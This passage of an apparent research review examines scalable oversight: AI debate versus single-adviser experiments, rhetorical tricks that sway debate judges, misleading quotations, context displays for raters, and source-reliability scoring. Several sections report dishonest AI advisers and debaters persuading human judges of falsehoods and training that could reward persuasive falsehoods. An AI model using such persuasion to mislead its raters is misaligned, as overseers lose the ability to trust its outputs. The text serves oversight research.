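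The average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story, so judges did not simply piece it together from quotations. A single adviser quoted more per round than the two debaters combined. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges had little reason to trust a lone adviser's unsupported statements, whereas in a debate a statement gained some credibility if the opponent could not refute it.

In 52% of the wrong verdicts from human consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. For compound K, that evidence would be the sentence about dropouts. In a debate, an opponent can quote it, but in 46% of the wrong verdicts from debates, the honest debater had not used important evidence when it was needed.

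Michael and colleagues also scored how well judges knew their own uncertainty. A judge who ended a session with probability *p* on the right answer, after choosing to continue *t* times, received

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

A judge who gave each answer 50% at the start and stopped would score −1. A judge who put 99% on the wrong answer would score about −6.6, so confident mistakes lower the score sharply. The average score was −0.89 for human debates and −1.24 for human consultancies, where judges had a single adviser. The consultancy judges chose the right answer 74% of the time, but they would have scored better on average if they had stopped at 50%.

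Debate lost its advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right in 78% of AI debates and 80% of AI consultancies. GPT-4 used quotations badly, supplying less than half as much new quoted text per round as people did. In debates, 35% of the text it quoted was repeated, compared with 3% for human debaters.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, then found a clear benefit from AI debate on questions from the same dataset. They used a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of its argument for each turn. A second model picked the version most likely to persuade the judge. Quotations that matched the source word for word carried a "verified" mark. The human judges, trained over several weeks, were right 88% of the time with a debate, 78% with a single AI adviser and 60% with no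 help.

Judges' accuracy with a single AI adviser was nearly the same in both studies (80% and 78%), while their accuracy with AI debate rose from 78% to 88%. The studies used different judges and questions, but this pattern fits the idea that better debaters help the judge. Khan and colleagues read the debates that judges got wrong and found that the most common cause of error was still a weak case for the right answer, usually because the model had chosen poor quotations.

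Letting judges ask the debaters questions made no difference to accuracy. This favors fixed transcripts, which take much less work because a system can write them in advance and show each one to any number of raters.

Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo judged debates most accurately when each side could only present quotations, less accurately when the sides could also argue, and least accurately when they could only argue. Of these tests, the quotations-only version is most like a display of sorted passages. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared debate with "double consultancy", in which the judge, also a language model, hears a separate adviser for each answer. Judge accuracy was 65.7% with debate and 62.0% with double consultancy on hard questions, and 82.5% and 82.2% on easy ones. Rebuttals may therefore add less than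 the presence of a second side, though human judges could respond differently.

### Debates about claims people already have views on

Raters often have opinions about medicine or politics, but rarely about the plot of an obscure science fiction story. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims that experts had checked against journal articles. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against a claim over three rounds, citing reference sources, and the judge could ask questions. In others, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for one side, chosen at random.

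Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies, in which they heard from only one adviser. Hearing a second side helped judges with mainstream views the most. Their final accuracy was 71.1% after debates and about 56% after consultancies. Sceptics' final accuracy was 69.0% after debates and 64.3% after consultancies, a difference that could be due to chance.

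The ten-point advantage for debate comes with a condition attached. By design the single adviser was wrong about half the time, which is far more often than a good AI system would be on most questions. The paper breaks its results down by whether the adviser was right and whether the judge already agreed. Adding those groups together gives the split that matters for over-reliance:

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
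|---|---|---|
| One adviser, arguing for the truth | 62% | 84% |
| One adviser, arguing for a falsehood | 61% | 37% |
| Debate | 63% | 70% |

These figures are close to those of Si and colleagues, even though that study used a different model, different claims and no rebuttals. In both studies, people with one-sided help were right about 85% of the time when the AI was right and a little over 35% when it was wrong. With two-sided help, their accuracy was between those figures. Based on the COVID-19 figures, a debate would lead to more accurate judgments than a single adviser only if the adviser was right less than about 70% of the time. That threshold would change if judges knew how reliable their adviser was and adjusted their trust to match.

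That makes a two-sided display seem like a poor choice for someone who just wants quick answers from a reliable system. But raters' verdicts are used for training, so if raters approve most of the persuasive falsehoods, training will reward those falsehoods, even if the raters are highly accurate on the easy, correct answers.

The debate sessions took about 11 minutes on average, roughly four times as long as Si and colleagues measured for reading ten passages. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but a project with a fixed budget would clearly get far fewer verdicts from debates.

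*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. The topics were little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and the debaters had no hidden text to quote. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about the topic, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed. The study had 507 participants across five conditions, and each person judged a single debate or consultancy.

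Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debates. With a single adviser it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. The sixteen-point gain is encouraging, but the debate group happened to start ten points lower than the adviser group. Their final accuracies differ by only about nine points, and 57.6% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. With a stronger model, judges remained far below the 88% that Khan and colleagues reached with verified quotations.

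Combining several people's verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues took a majority vote among judges who had each read the debate, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised it to 65.3%. Having judges discuss the debate before deciding did not improve accuracy further, so a developer could just collect independent verdicts.

Individual judges were also more accurate when they were confident. Those who had read a debate were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 74.0% of the time when they reported a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A developer could accept confident verdicts and send the rest to more raters. This would reduce errors but not eliminate them, since about one in four confident verdicts was wrong.

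### Why the results differ

Debate has helped most when the judge could not see the source, as in the experiments with science fiction stories, where the debaters' quotations were the judge's only evidence. Carro and colleagues conclude from earlier work, much of it with models as judges, that when the debaters have no extra information, debate does not reliably beat a judge who answers directly. Si and colleagues likewise found that two explanations were no better than the passages GPT-3.5 wrote them from. For compound K, a debate would probably help a rater who has no time to read ten trial reports, but it would help less if the rater needed to read only one paragraph.

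Access to the source can't be the whole explanation, because the judges in the first study by Parrish and colleagues had not read the full text either, and arguments did not help them. Those exchanges were short, which may have mattered. Michael and colleagues found that in 25% of the wrong verdicts from human debates, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. But Khan and colleagues found that model judges did no better with more than one or two rounds. The early and later studies also differed in who argued and how much practice the judges had, so it is unclear which change produced the improvement.

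As debaters become more skilful, honest ones find the decisive passage more often and dishonest ones hide it better. Whether debate will keep working as models improve depends on which effect is larger. The results so far favour the honest side. As Khan and colleagues selected for more persuasive arguments, model judges became more accurate when they heard a debate and less accurate when they heard from a single adviser.

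But AI models were bad at defending wrong answers in some of these experiments, so debate and consultancy may be less safe than the results suggest. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 adviser argued for the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. Judges often caught it in a clumsy lie or got it to give good arguments for the other side. Dishonest human advisers fooled the judge in 40% of their sessions. Khan and colleagues also found that their models often conceded when defending the wrong answer, and had to adjust the models' instructions to reduce this.

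Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, made one side more persuasive without giving it better facts. AI debaters argued about which of two suspects had committed the crime in a detective story, and 369 participants chose a culprit after reading one debate. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: it relied on an early piece of information, wrote at greater length, used a logical fallacy or used jargon. This was sometimes the side accusing the real culprit and sometimes the side accusing an innocent suspect.

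On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, even though every participant could read the other side's reply. The study was too small to show which trick worked. The researchers had rewritten each debate until at least one of six language models changed its verdict, so ordinary rhetoric may have a weaker effect.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This is weak evidence that speaking order matters, because the experiment used only four stories and the order was fixed within each one. The honest side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the first pair may have been easier to judge. Randomising the order for each rater takes no extra effort and would stop any order effect from favouring one side across a whole set of ratings.

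Only 30% of participants correctly named the side using a trick. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Telling raters to look for physical evidence may be more practical. Participants whose reasons focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on things like motive. People who look for physical evidence may just be better judges, so this doesn't prove that the instruction would help. Liu and colleagues propose testing it, for example with a checklist that asks about the evidence before asking for a verdict.

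Verified quotations make falsehoods harder to defend, and Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates that use them. Without verification, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was true. However, questions about fiction are an unusually favourable case, because the text contains the right answer and should have few real passages supporting a wrong one. Someone defending compound K could quote four real trials, and the judge would still have to decide how to weigh them against six null ones.

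### When the two sides are not equal

Two columns of the same length make the evidence look evenly divided. A small trial that contradicts ten good trials of a drug would get half the screen, which may persuade a rater that scientists disagree. Journalists call this false balance, and it is the main objection to two-sided displays.

The experiments offer some indirect evidence of how serious the problem is. In the study by Si and colleagues, on claims that GPT-3.5 had judged correctly, people who saw only its explanation were 87% accurate, while people who saw arguments for both sides were 73% accurate. Adding an argument for the false side therefore lowered accuracy, but people who saw both arguments still did better than people who saw only the claim (61%).

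The COVID-19 debates come closer to the situation critics worry about, since many of the judges already accepted the scientific consensus. Among judges with mainstream views, about 15.5% of debate sessions ended with the judge switching from the wrong verdict to the right one, and 8.6% ended with the opposite switch. Switches from right to wrong were more common with a single adviser who was wrong half the time, at 22.9% of sessions.

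Neither result settles whether showing both sides creates false balance. Rahman and colleagues selected claims whose false versions sounded plausible, and half of the judges were sceptics by design. By contrast, most raters would reject a claim such as "vaccines contain microchips" at once, and a fluent argument for it could only make their judgements less accurate. To measure false balance, researchers would need to include claims that are already settled and compare a two-sided display with one that shows the evidence in proportion. None of the experiments with human judges described here did this.

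One way to answer the objection is to show how much evidence each side has. For the drug, the display could show that ten trials found a benefit and one did not, and list the size and design of each. In a debate, the stronger side can point out that it has more evidence, which is an advantage over two separate explanations. But the judge has to take the number of trials on trust unless someone can quote a systematic review, because a quotation from one trial doesn't show what the others found.

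Counts can also be wrong because the search missed evidence. Suppose a search for trials of compound K finds all four favourable trials but only one of the six null ones. That is 17% of the counter-evidence, about the share that the leading systems found in the TREC evaluation. The display would then show four trials in favour and one against, when the true balance is four to six. Equal columns would be less misleading. A count is safe only when the search finds about the same share of the evidence on each side, or when the display shows how many opposing trials the search has probably missed.

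The other reply is to let the system leave one side empty and say that it found no credible opposition. GPT-3.5 sometimes did something like this by accident. When asked to explain why a true claim was false, it occasionally said that the claim was true. The two explanations could also agree less directly. For example, one false claim was that only one verified original of the sled from the film *Citizen Kane* existed, and both explanations mentioned more than one. In Si and colleagues' study, 26.9% of the reasons workers gave for their verdicts were that the two sides agreed, and these workers generally adopted the shared answer.

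Raters can therefore use an AI's failure to argue a position as a signal. That signal will weaken as models get better at defending whatever they are told to defend, so developers would have to explicitly allow systems to decline. But a system that decides which objections are credible is acting as a single adviser again, which brings back part of the original problem. If it wrongly dismisses the six null trials, the rater sees only the favourable ones and is as vulnerable as the workers who read one wrong explanation. Listing each dismissed objection with the reason would let a suspicious rater check the decision without giving every weak objection half the screen.

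## How much context to show around a quotation

The sentence that undermines the misleading quotation about compound K comes right after it in the trial report, so showing a rater a little more of the page would be enough to reveal the problem without a debate. Extending the displayed context, the part of the source that a rater sees around a quotation, is therefore a fairly easy remedy. It is hard to decide how much to show, though, because the important sentence isn't always the next one, and each added sentence takes time to read.

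GopherCite's raters saw none of the text around the quotation. Menick and colleagues had three or six people judge each answer and took the majority verdict, which reduces the effect of one person's careless mistake. But a majority vote can't make up for missing context, because every rater sees the same fragment.

Quotations seem to lose their context fairly rarely in ordinary use. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, had GPT-4 answer questions almost entirely in quotations, and crowdworkers checked whether the sources supported the answers. Only three of 1,383 citations failed, and in all three the model had taken the quotation out of context. But the model chose its quotations from snippets of about 1,000 characters, so the check may have missed corrections further away in the source. Quotations could also be taken out of context more often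 by a model whose training rewards persuasive quotations.

### When missing context matters

In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) proposed a test for missing context. They were studying software that splits a long AI answer into short claims and checks each one separately. Researchers usually ask people whether a claim makes sense on its own, but Metropolitansky and Larson argue that these judgments are subjective and often irrelevant to fact-checking.

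The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" makes sense on its own but can still mislead a fact-checker. If the original sentence was about a podcast on electric vehicles, the fact-checker might find Smith opposing healthcare regulations and wrongly mark the claim false. Other claims omit a detail but are clear without more context. For example, a claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount and helped secure Bush's presidency doesn't name the court, but only one court fits.

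One proposal is that missing context matters only if adding it would change the verdict. A language model first writes a full version of the claim, with as much context as it can include. The system then searches for evidence on the short and full versions separately, and checks whether what it found supports each one. The missing context mattered if the evidence supports only one version.

They applied this test to claims that four extraction methods had drawn from 396 answers by Microsoft Copilot. The verdict changed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the method and the search engine. Some of these changes may have come from differences between the two searches rather than from the added context.

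In another 7.0% to 9.8% of cases, both versions had support, but the evidence for the short version did not support the full one. For example, a page about a man who designs buildings could support "Miller has been described as an architect", although the original sentence was about Stephen Miller and Donald Trump's immigration policies. Both versions get the same verdict, but a rater could be shown evidence about the wrong man.

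Metropolitansky and Larson tested claims that had lost context. In the compound K example, the evidence has lost context instead, so the test should keep the claim fixed and vary the displayed text. A careful rater who saw only the quotation would mark "compound K shortens colds" as supported by the trial. If the rater also saw the next sentence, about the dropouts, they would mark the claim unsupported, so the display should include that sentence. It can leave out a sentence naming the hospital where the trial took place, because that would not change the verdict.

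Adapting the test to quotations also means dropping Metropolitansky and Larson's requirement that the full version of a claim imply the short one. The requirement works when context only makes a vague claim more specific, but a full account of the compound K trial does not imply that the compound works. Keeping the requirement would exclude corrections that reverse a quotation, which are the most important ones to find.

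A system also can't use the test to choose which text to leave unread, because a person or model has to read the rest of the document before deciding that the rater doesn't need it.

### Neighbouring sentences and paragraphs

The table compares six kinds of display for the compound K quotation.

| What the rater sees | Would the dropout sentence appear? | What the display can miss |
|---|---|---|
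| One sentence on either side | Yes | Anything further away |
| The whole paragraph | Yes, unless a new paragraph begins after the quotation | Limits stated in another section, a table or a footnote |
| Several retrieved passages | Only if the search returns the passage containing it | Corrections worded differently from the query |
| Text that expands on request | Only if the rater opens it | Anything the rater has no reason to suspect |
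| The whole document | Yes | Nothing in the document, but the rater may overlook it |
| A stand-alone rewrite | Only if the rewriter adds it | Whatever the rewriter leaves out or gets wrong |

The simplest option is to show a fixed number of neighbouring sentences, because a program can copy them without interpreting the text. It should include sentences from both before and after the quotation. In their experiments, Metropolitansky and Larson gave the model the five sentences before each sentence it was working on. That may be enough to resolve pronouns, which usually refer to something earlier, but the five sentences before the compound K quotation would not include the correction that follows it.

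Five sentences can be too few even on one side. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a bullet point that reads "Investing in renewable energy sources." The bullet could be advice or something a company has done, and the line that introduces the list may be far above it.

One failure that Worledge and colleagues found shows why the text on both sides of a quotation matters. Asked about the right to property under India's constitution, the model quoted the statement that it is a legal right but not a fundamental one. The quotation came from an exam question. An instruction to consider the following statements preceded it, and a question about which were correct followed. Readers could not tell from the quotation alone that the page was not asserting the statement.

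Evidence is often too spread out to fit in a small window. Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, studied 1,485 Wikipedia articles about people, using a language model to identify up to three sentences of evidence for each claim. When a claim in the body of an article needed more than one sentence from its cited source, those sentences were 8.7 sentences apart on average. For claims in an article's introduction, whose evidence came from the body of the same article, the average was 14.6 sentences. A window of two sentences on either side would usually miss part of this evidence.

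These distances are mostly between pieces of supporting evidence, so they don't show how far a correction usually is from the statement it corrects. In a trial report, a limitation might appear one sentence after the finding it qualifies or several pages later.

Showing the whole paragraph around a quotation respects the author's own divisions and avoids cutting an explanation in half. But paragraphs vary greatly in length. A news article may have one sentence per paragraph, so showing the paragraph adds nothing, while a paragraph in a court judgment can fill a page. Showing more text also makes it harder to see which sentences matter, a drawback Walden and colleagues raise when they consider searching for longer passages.

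### Passages, explanations and whole documents

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared a whole document with shorter forms of help. They recruited 162 people in the United States and divided them equally among three conditions. Everyone judged answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three popular science articles about threatened animals. The five answers for each article covered the study's location, the technology it used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong.

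One group could read and search the whole article as a PDF. A second group saw the three paragraphs that BM25, a keyword-search formula, ranked as the best matches for the answer and its category. The third group saw an explanation by the language model GPT-OSS 20B, but not the article.

| | Whole PDF | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average seconds per judgment (correct judgments only) | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
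| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Share of answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Accuracy on right answers (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Accuracy on wrong answers (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |

The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but they accepted answers at very different rates. About 70% of the answers were right, so a group that judged perfectly would have accepted about 70%. People with an AI explanation accepted significantly more than that, and people with passages accepted significantly fewer.

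The last two rows follow from the rows above them if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Let *r* be accuracy on right answers and *w* accuracy on wrong ones. Then:

overall accuracy = 0.7*r* + 0.3*w*

share accepted = 0.7*r* + 0.3(1 − *w*)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.6*w* − 0.3, so for the AI explanation *w* = (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 41%. These are estimates, but Irons and colleagues also measured accuracy on wrong answers directly, and it was significantly lower with the AI explanation than with either the PDF or the passages.

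People who read the explanation therefore accepted more than half of the wrong answers. They were about as confident in their judgments as the other groups and had more trust in the AI that produced the answers. Si and colleagues found similar over-reliance with GPT-3.5's explanations.

Part of the effect may come from how Irons and colleagues set up the explanations. They told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. In fact, they had instructed the model to justify the answer, although it sometimes explained why the answer was wrong. An explanation from a model that had really checked the answer might have done less harm.

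The passages look like a good compromise. If wrong judgments take as long as correct ones, a rater would make about 109 judgments an hour with passages, about 91 of them correct, and about 79 with the PDF, about 67 of them correct. The passages also seem to have led people to reject more wrong answers, but more right ones too, so they may have made people more sceptical in general without making them much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

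An exploratory analysis by Irons and colleagues suggests that short extracts work less well for answers that combine several pieces of information (the threats, the main finding and the recommendations) than for simple answers (the location and the technology). For simple answers, accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. For combined answers, people with the PDF were significantly more accurate than people with the AI explanation. They were also more accurate than people with passages, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.08).

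People given passages accepted fewer of the combined answers than people given the PDF. Irons and colleagues speculate that people rejected an answer when the passages didn't contain enough to confirm it. If so, a project that uses passages should let raters answer "not enough information" and should send those items to someone with the full document. Otherwise, it will record missing context as an AI error.

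The PDF probably worked better here than it would in many rating projects, because the articles were written for the general public and participants could read one article and use it for five answers. A rater who receives a different medical paper with every quotation would have to start again each time.

The study also doesn't test misleading quotations. A language model invented the wrong answers, for example by placing a Scottish study in Alberta, and a passage that mentions Scotland is enough to reveal that error. With compound K, a keyword search for the claim would probably return the quotation. The correction mentions neither the compound nor colds, so the search would return it only if it was in the same paragraph as the quotation or if another part of its own paragraph matched the query.

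None of the studies described here varied how much text was shown around a quotation that someone had deliberately cut to mislead. *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes software trained to recognize headline quotations that change what a speaker meant, so that no quotation in the article has the same meaning. But the method doesn't show how much of the article a reader would need to see.

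A direct experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could choose quotations whose corrections are one, five or twenty sentences away and mix them with fair quotations from similar documents. They could randomly assign raters to see the quotation alone, a few neighbouring sentences, the paragraph or the whole document. Accuracy on the misleading quotations would show how well each display protects raters, and accuracy on the fair ones would show whether longer displays make raters too suspicious.

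### Text that expands on request

A display can start with a short quotation and let the rater open more of the source. This saves time on easy items, but it depends on raters knowing when to look. The compound K quotation seems complete, so a rater has little reason to open more.

The experiment by Irons and colleagues can't show how often people would look at supporting information. Participants had to click a button to see it, and the researchers excluded articles for which people had not opened enough of it. This exclusion was reasonable for comparing the three kinds of information, but it means that the results describe people who looked. In a real project, some raters would skip the extra text, especially if they were paid by the item.

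Systems can also find the extra text when the rater asks for it. In *LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025), a user highlights part of an AI answer and the system finds the matching words in the sources. This is meant to avoid two problems with fixed citations. A citation for a whole sentence can leave the user with several long extracts to read when they want to check only one detail, and a citation for a few words can leave out context needed to understand them.

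Suppose a user highlights the words "They deserve to know what they are eating" in an answer about food labels. The system first rewrites the words so that they make sense alone, replacing "they" with "consumers", and then searches the source documents for the parts that support the rewritten statement. Hirsch and colleagues found that this can greatly shorten the text users have to read, although finding the right source text for the rewritten statements remained difficult.

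A more basic limitation for misleading quotations is that the method aims to return only the text needed to support the highlighted statement. Even a perfect system would leave out the sentence about dropouts, because it does not support the claim that compound K shortens colds. A version for raters should also look for text in the same document that limits or contradicts the statement.

### Rewriting the quotation to stand alone

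Another option is decontextualization, which means rewriting a sentence so that a reader can understand it correctly without its surroundings. For example, "It shortened them by two days" could become "Compound K shortened colds by two days". The rater then doesn't have to search a paragraph for the necessary context.

Rewriting evidence sentences to stand alone helps software find them and use them to judge claims. In *From Articles to Premises*, Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite 49,718 sentences from PolitiFact fact-checks, each containing a link to a source, so that they made sense outside the article. A keyword search using the original claim then ranked the relevant evidence higher, with mean reciprocal rank rising from 0.43 to between 0.46 and 0.59, depending on which model did the rewriting. Models also judged the claims better when given the rewritten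 sentences. Sahitaj and colleagues did not test whether people judged the claims more accurately.

A rewrite can add too little context. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of an AI answer about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson that includes the claim that she won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If a system only replaces "she" with "Ann Jansson", a page about someone else with that name could appear to confirm the claim. Adding "the Swedish footballer" prevents this.

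But adding her date of birth and her club as well could make a true statement appear unsupported, because few pages about her would mention every detail. Gunjal and Durrett therefore propose that the rewrite must mean the same on its own as the original did in context, and that the best of the rewrites that meet this condition is the one that the most documents would fully support.

They compared three ways of rewriting claims with GPT-4 Turbo and judged 25 claims by hand:

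| Method | About right | Too much added | Still ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple instruction to add context | 16% | 56% | 28% |
| More cautious instruction (SAFE) | 24% | 0% | 76% |
| Gunjal and Durrett's two-step method | 52% | 24% | 24% |

The two-step method first asks the model whether the main name could refer to several people and, if so, what kind of detail, such as a profession, would tell them apart. It then adds that detail. This method worked best, but nearly half of its rewrites still added too much or too little, and the percentages are rough because there were only 25 claims.

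A rewrite that meets both conditions may still leave the compound K quotation misleading. "In a trial of compound K for colds, patients who took the compound recovered sooner" identifies the treatment and the illness, and a reader could easily think it complete. The first condition requires the dropout result only if that result counts as part of the sentence's meaning in context. A rewriter that only replaces pronouns and explains names would leave out the dropout result. This narrow kind of decontextualization makes quotations clearer, which could make a misleading quotation more convincing.

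The rewriter may also distort the source. Metropolitansky and Larson measured how often four methods produced claims that did not follow from the original text and its context. The share was about 1% for the two best methods, 3.4% for the third and 10.9% for the worst. A language model made these judgments and agreed with the researchers on 75 of the 80 claims they checked. The methods also split sentences, so not all the errors came from the added context.

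Sahitaj and colleagues found no factual inconsistencies in a sample of 100 rewritten sentences from one of their strongest models. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be up to about 3%. The annotators were mainly judging whether each sentence made sense alone and what kind of evidence it contained, so they may have missed subtle changes in meaning.

Automatic checks can miss invented details too. To measure faithfulness, Sahitaj and colleagues used a model that estimates whether the rewritten sentence implies the original. "The unemployment rate doubled in 2016, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics" implies that the rate doubled in 2016, even if the rewriter named the wrong agency. Their score also rewards words that were not in the original, to penalize rewrites that merely copied it. A developer would need a second check that every added detail appears in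 the source.

Showing the original beside the rewrite would let raters compare them, as Sahitaj and colleagues recommend. It would also preserve the verbatim check, which a rewritten quotation alone would fail. But comparing the two takes time. When Worledge and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase its quoted answers, people took over 40% longer to check each sentence against its sources.

Putting inferred context in brackets may be a better compromise. Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's extraction method, can do this, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". A rater can see which words were added, and a program can remove them and check the rest against the source. Claimify also doesn't rewrite a sentence when the context leaves its meaning unclear. For evidence, that would be a good reason to show the original passage instead.

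### The legal rule of completeness

Selective quotation was a problem in courts long before it was one in AI systems. Under Rule 106 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, known as the rule of completeness, if one side presents only part of a statement, the other side may require the court to hear the rest, or a related statement, when fairness calls for considering them together.

Suppose a murder suspect told the police, "I owned that gun, but I sold it months before the killing." A prosecutor who presented only the first half would give the jury a false impression. Some courts used to let the prosecutor keep out the second half as hearsay, a statement made outside court that someone offers as proof of what it says. Since December 2023, an amended rule has allowed the missing part in despite a hearsay objection. The amendment also extended the rule to unrecorded spoken statements.

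The rule lets the other side add only the parts of the suspect's statement that correct a misleading impression, which makes the standard similar to the verdict-change test. The other side can also insist that the missing part be heard immediately, without waiting for its own turn to present evidence. The equivalent for raters would be to put the sentence about dropouts beside the quotation. A link would be much weaker, since raters may never open it.

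In court, the other side usually has a strong reason to find the missing part. A rater working alone has no such opponent, but the adversary that Menick and colleagues proposed could fill this role by searching the source document for any passage that changes the verdict. This is much easier than searching the whole web for counter-evidence, because the document is already available and finite.

The adversary could still abuse the rule by adding a trivial limitation to every good quotation. In court, a judge decides such disputes. A rating system would need a model or a second rater to decide whether the addition affects the claim, and developers would need to measure how often that decision is wrong.

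### A rule for "enough"

These ideas suggest a practical rule: the displayed context is enough when a careful rater would reach the same verdict, for the same reason, after reading the whole document. If *V*(*c*, *S*) is the verdict on claim *c* from the displayed text *S*, and *D* is the whole document, the first part of the rule is:

*V*(*c*, *S*) = *V*(*c*, *D*)

For compound K, a rater who sees only the quotation would answer "supported", but one who reads the whole trial report would answer "not supported", so the quotation is not enough. Adding the next sentence, which contains the correction, changes the answer to "not supported", so those two sentences are enough. If the correction came forty sentences later, the display could show the same two sentences with the gap clearly marked, and the rater would not need to read everything in between.

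The verdicts should include "partly supported". Otherwise, the rule would not account for an omitted limit that weakens a claim without overturning it, such as the fact that a trial included only adults. The condition about reasons covers cases like the two architects named Miller, where the verdict is right but the evidence is about the wrong person.

A model could apply the rule by reading the whole document and choosing the shortest set of passages that leads to the same verdict as the full text. But if the model misses the correction, it would show the rater too little context and give no warning. The display should therefore include a few neighbouring sentences by default, add any distant passage the model marks as decisive, and let the rater open the whole document.

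Developers can test whether the normal display shows enough context by giving a random sample of items to two groups of raters, one with the normal display and one with the whole document. Raters sometimes disagree even when they see the same display, so the comparison needs a baseline. Suppose two raters who both see the normal display disagree on 8% of items, while a rater who sees the normal display and a rater who sees the whole document disagree on 14%. The difference of six percentage points is a rough estimate of how often the missing context changes a rating. If most of those changes are from "supported" with the normal display to "not supported" with the whole document, raters are approving claims they would reject if they saw more context, and the normal display should show more.

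## How sources are scored for reliability

A source score is a number or grade that estimates how far a rater can trust a website, publisher or document. It is useful when a page itself is wrong, because showing the rater the whole page doesn't help then. For example, the company that sells compound K can state on its website that the compound shortens colds, and the text around that claim won't correct it.

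Some scores come from people who study a site's practices, and others from software that analyzes its text, its links or how often it agrees with other sources. These methods are less independent than they seem, because researchers train or test many of the automatic ones on the same few sets of human ratings.

### Ratings by people

NewsGuard, founded in 2018 by two veterans of American journalism, employs journalists to rate news outlets. It has rated 38,742 news sources, including 12,765 websites, according to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), a court filing discussed below. An analyst judges each site on nine criteria, such as whether it corrects its errors, discloses who owns it and avoids repeatedly publishing false information. Each criterion is worth a set number of points, totalling 100. Senior staff check each rating, and the publisher can respond before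 it appears. NewsGuard publishes its reasons and examples alongside the score.

The score mostly measures a site's practices rather than the share of its statements that are true. In NewsGuard's long-published weights, avoiding repeated falsehoods is the heaviest criterion, at 22 points, and four criteria about openness, such as labelling advertisements, are worth 25 together. A site that kept publishing falsehoods but met every other criterion could in principle score 78. NewsGuard says more than 2,000 sites have improved their practices after dealing with its staff. Some of those changes probably improved the reporting, but a site can gain points just by naming its owner.

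Media Bias/Fact Check, a free website that many researchers use, grades each outlet's political bias and, on a scale from "very high" to "very low", its factual reporting. The factual grade depends heavily on how often the outlet has failed fact checks, so an outlet that fact-checkers seldom look at may keep a better grade than it deserves.

The editors of English Wikipedia maintain a list of "perennial sources", whose reliability they have argued about repeatedly. An editor sums up the arguments and records a verdict such as "generally reliable", "no consensus", "generally unreliable" or "deprecated". Editors should normally avoid deprecated sources altogether. They can rate parts of one publisher differently. For example, they have rated staff articles on the *Forbes* website as generally reliable and posts there by outside contributors as generally unreliable.

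Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High Level of Correspondence Across Different News Domain Quality Rating Sets*, compared six sets of expert ratings and found that the ratings generally correlated highly. They then combined the sets, estimating the missing ratings, to produce scores for 11,520 websites.

This is good evidence that the ratings aren't arbitrary. But raters' scores can correlate highly across thousands of sites even if the raters disagree sharply about a few dozen prominent ones, because most of the agreement may come from easy cases, such as a national news agency and a site that invents stories. Raters who rely on the same fact checks will also make some of the same mistakes.

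### Classifiers trained on text and links

People can't rate every site, so researchers have trained software to predict the ratings. *Predicting Factuality of Reporting and Bias of News Media Sources* (Baly, Karadzhov and colleagues, 2018) studies 1,066 outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated. Its classifier used a sample of each outlet's articles and the outlet's Wikipedia page, Twitter account, web address and traffic. Given three levels of factuality, it chose the right one for about 65% of the outlets. Always guessing the most common level would have been right for about 51%.

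Links between sites are another clue. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, started from a small set of sites that a person had checked, and let trust spread from them along links. In simplified form, the trust of a page *p* is

trust(*p*) = 0.85 × Σ [trust(*q*) / links(*q*)] + 0.15 × seed(*p*)

The sum covers every page *q* that links to *p*, and links(*q*) is the number of links on page *q*. The term seed(*p*) is page *p*'s share of the starting trust, which is zero unless a person checked the page. The software repeats the calculation until the scores barely change. A page two clicks from a checked site gets some trust, but a ring of spam sites that link only to each other gets none.

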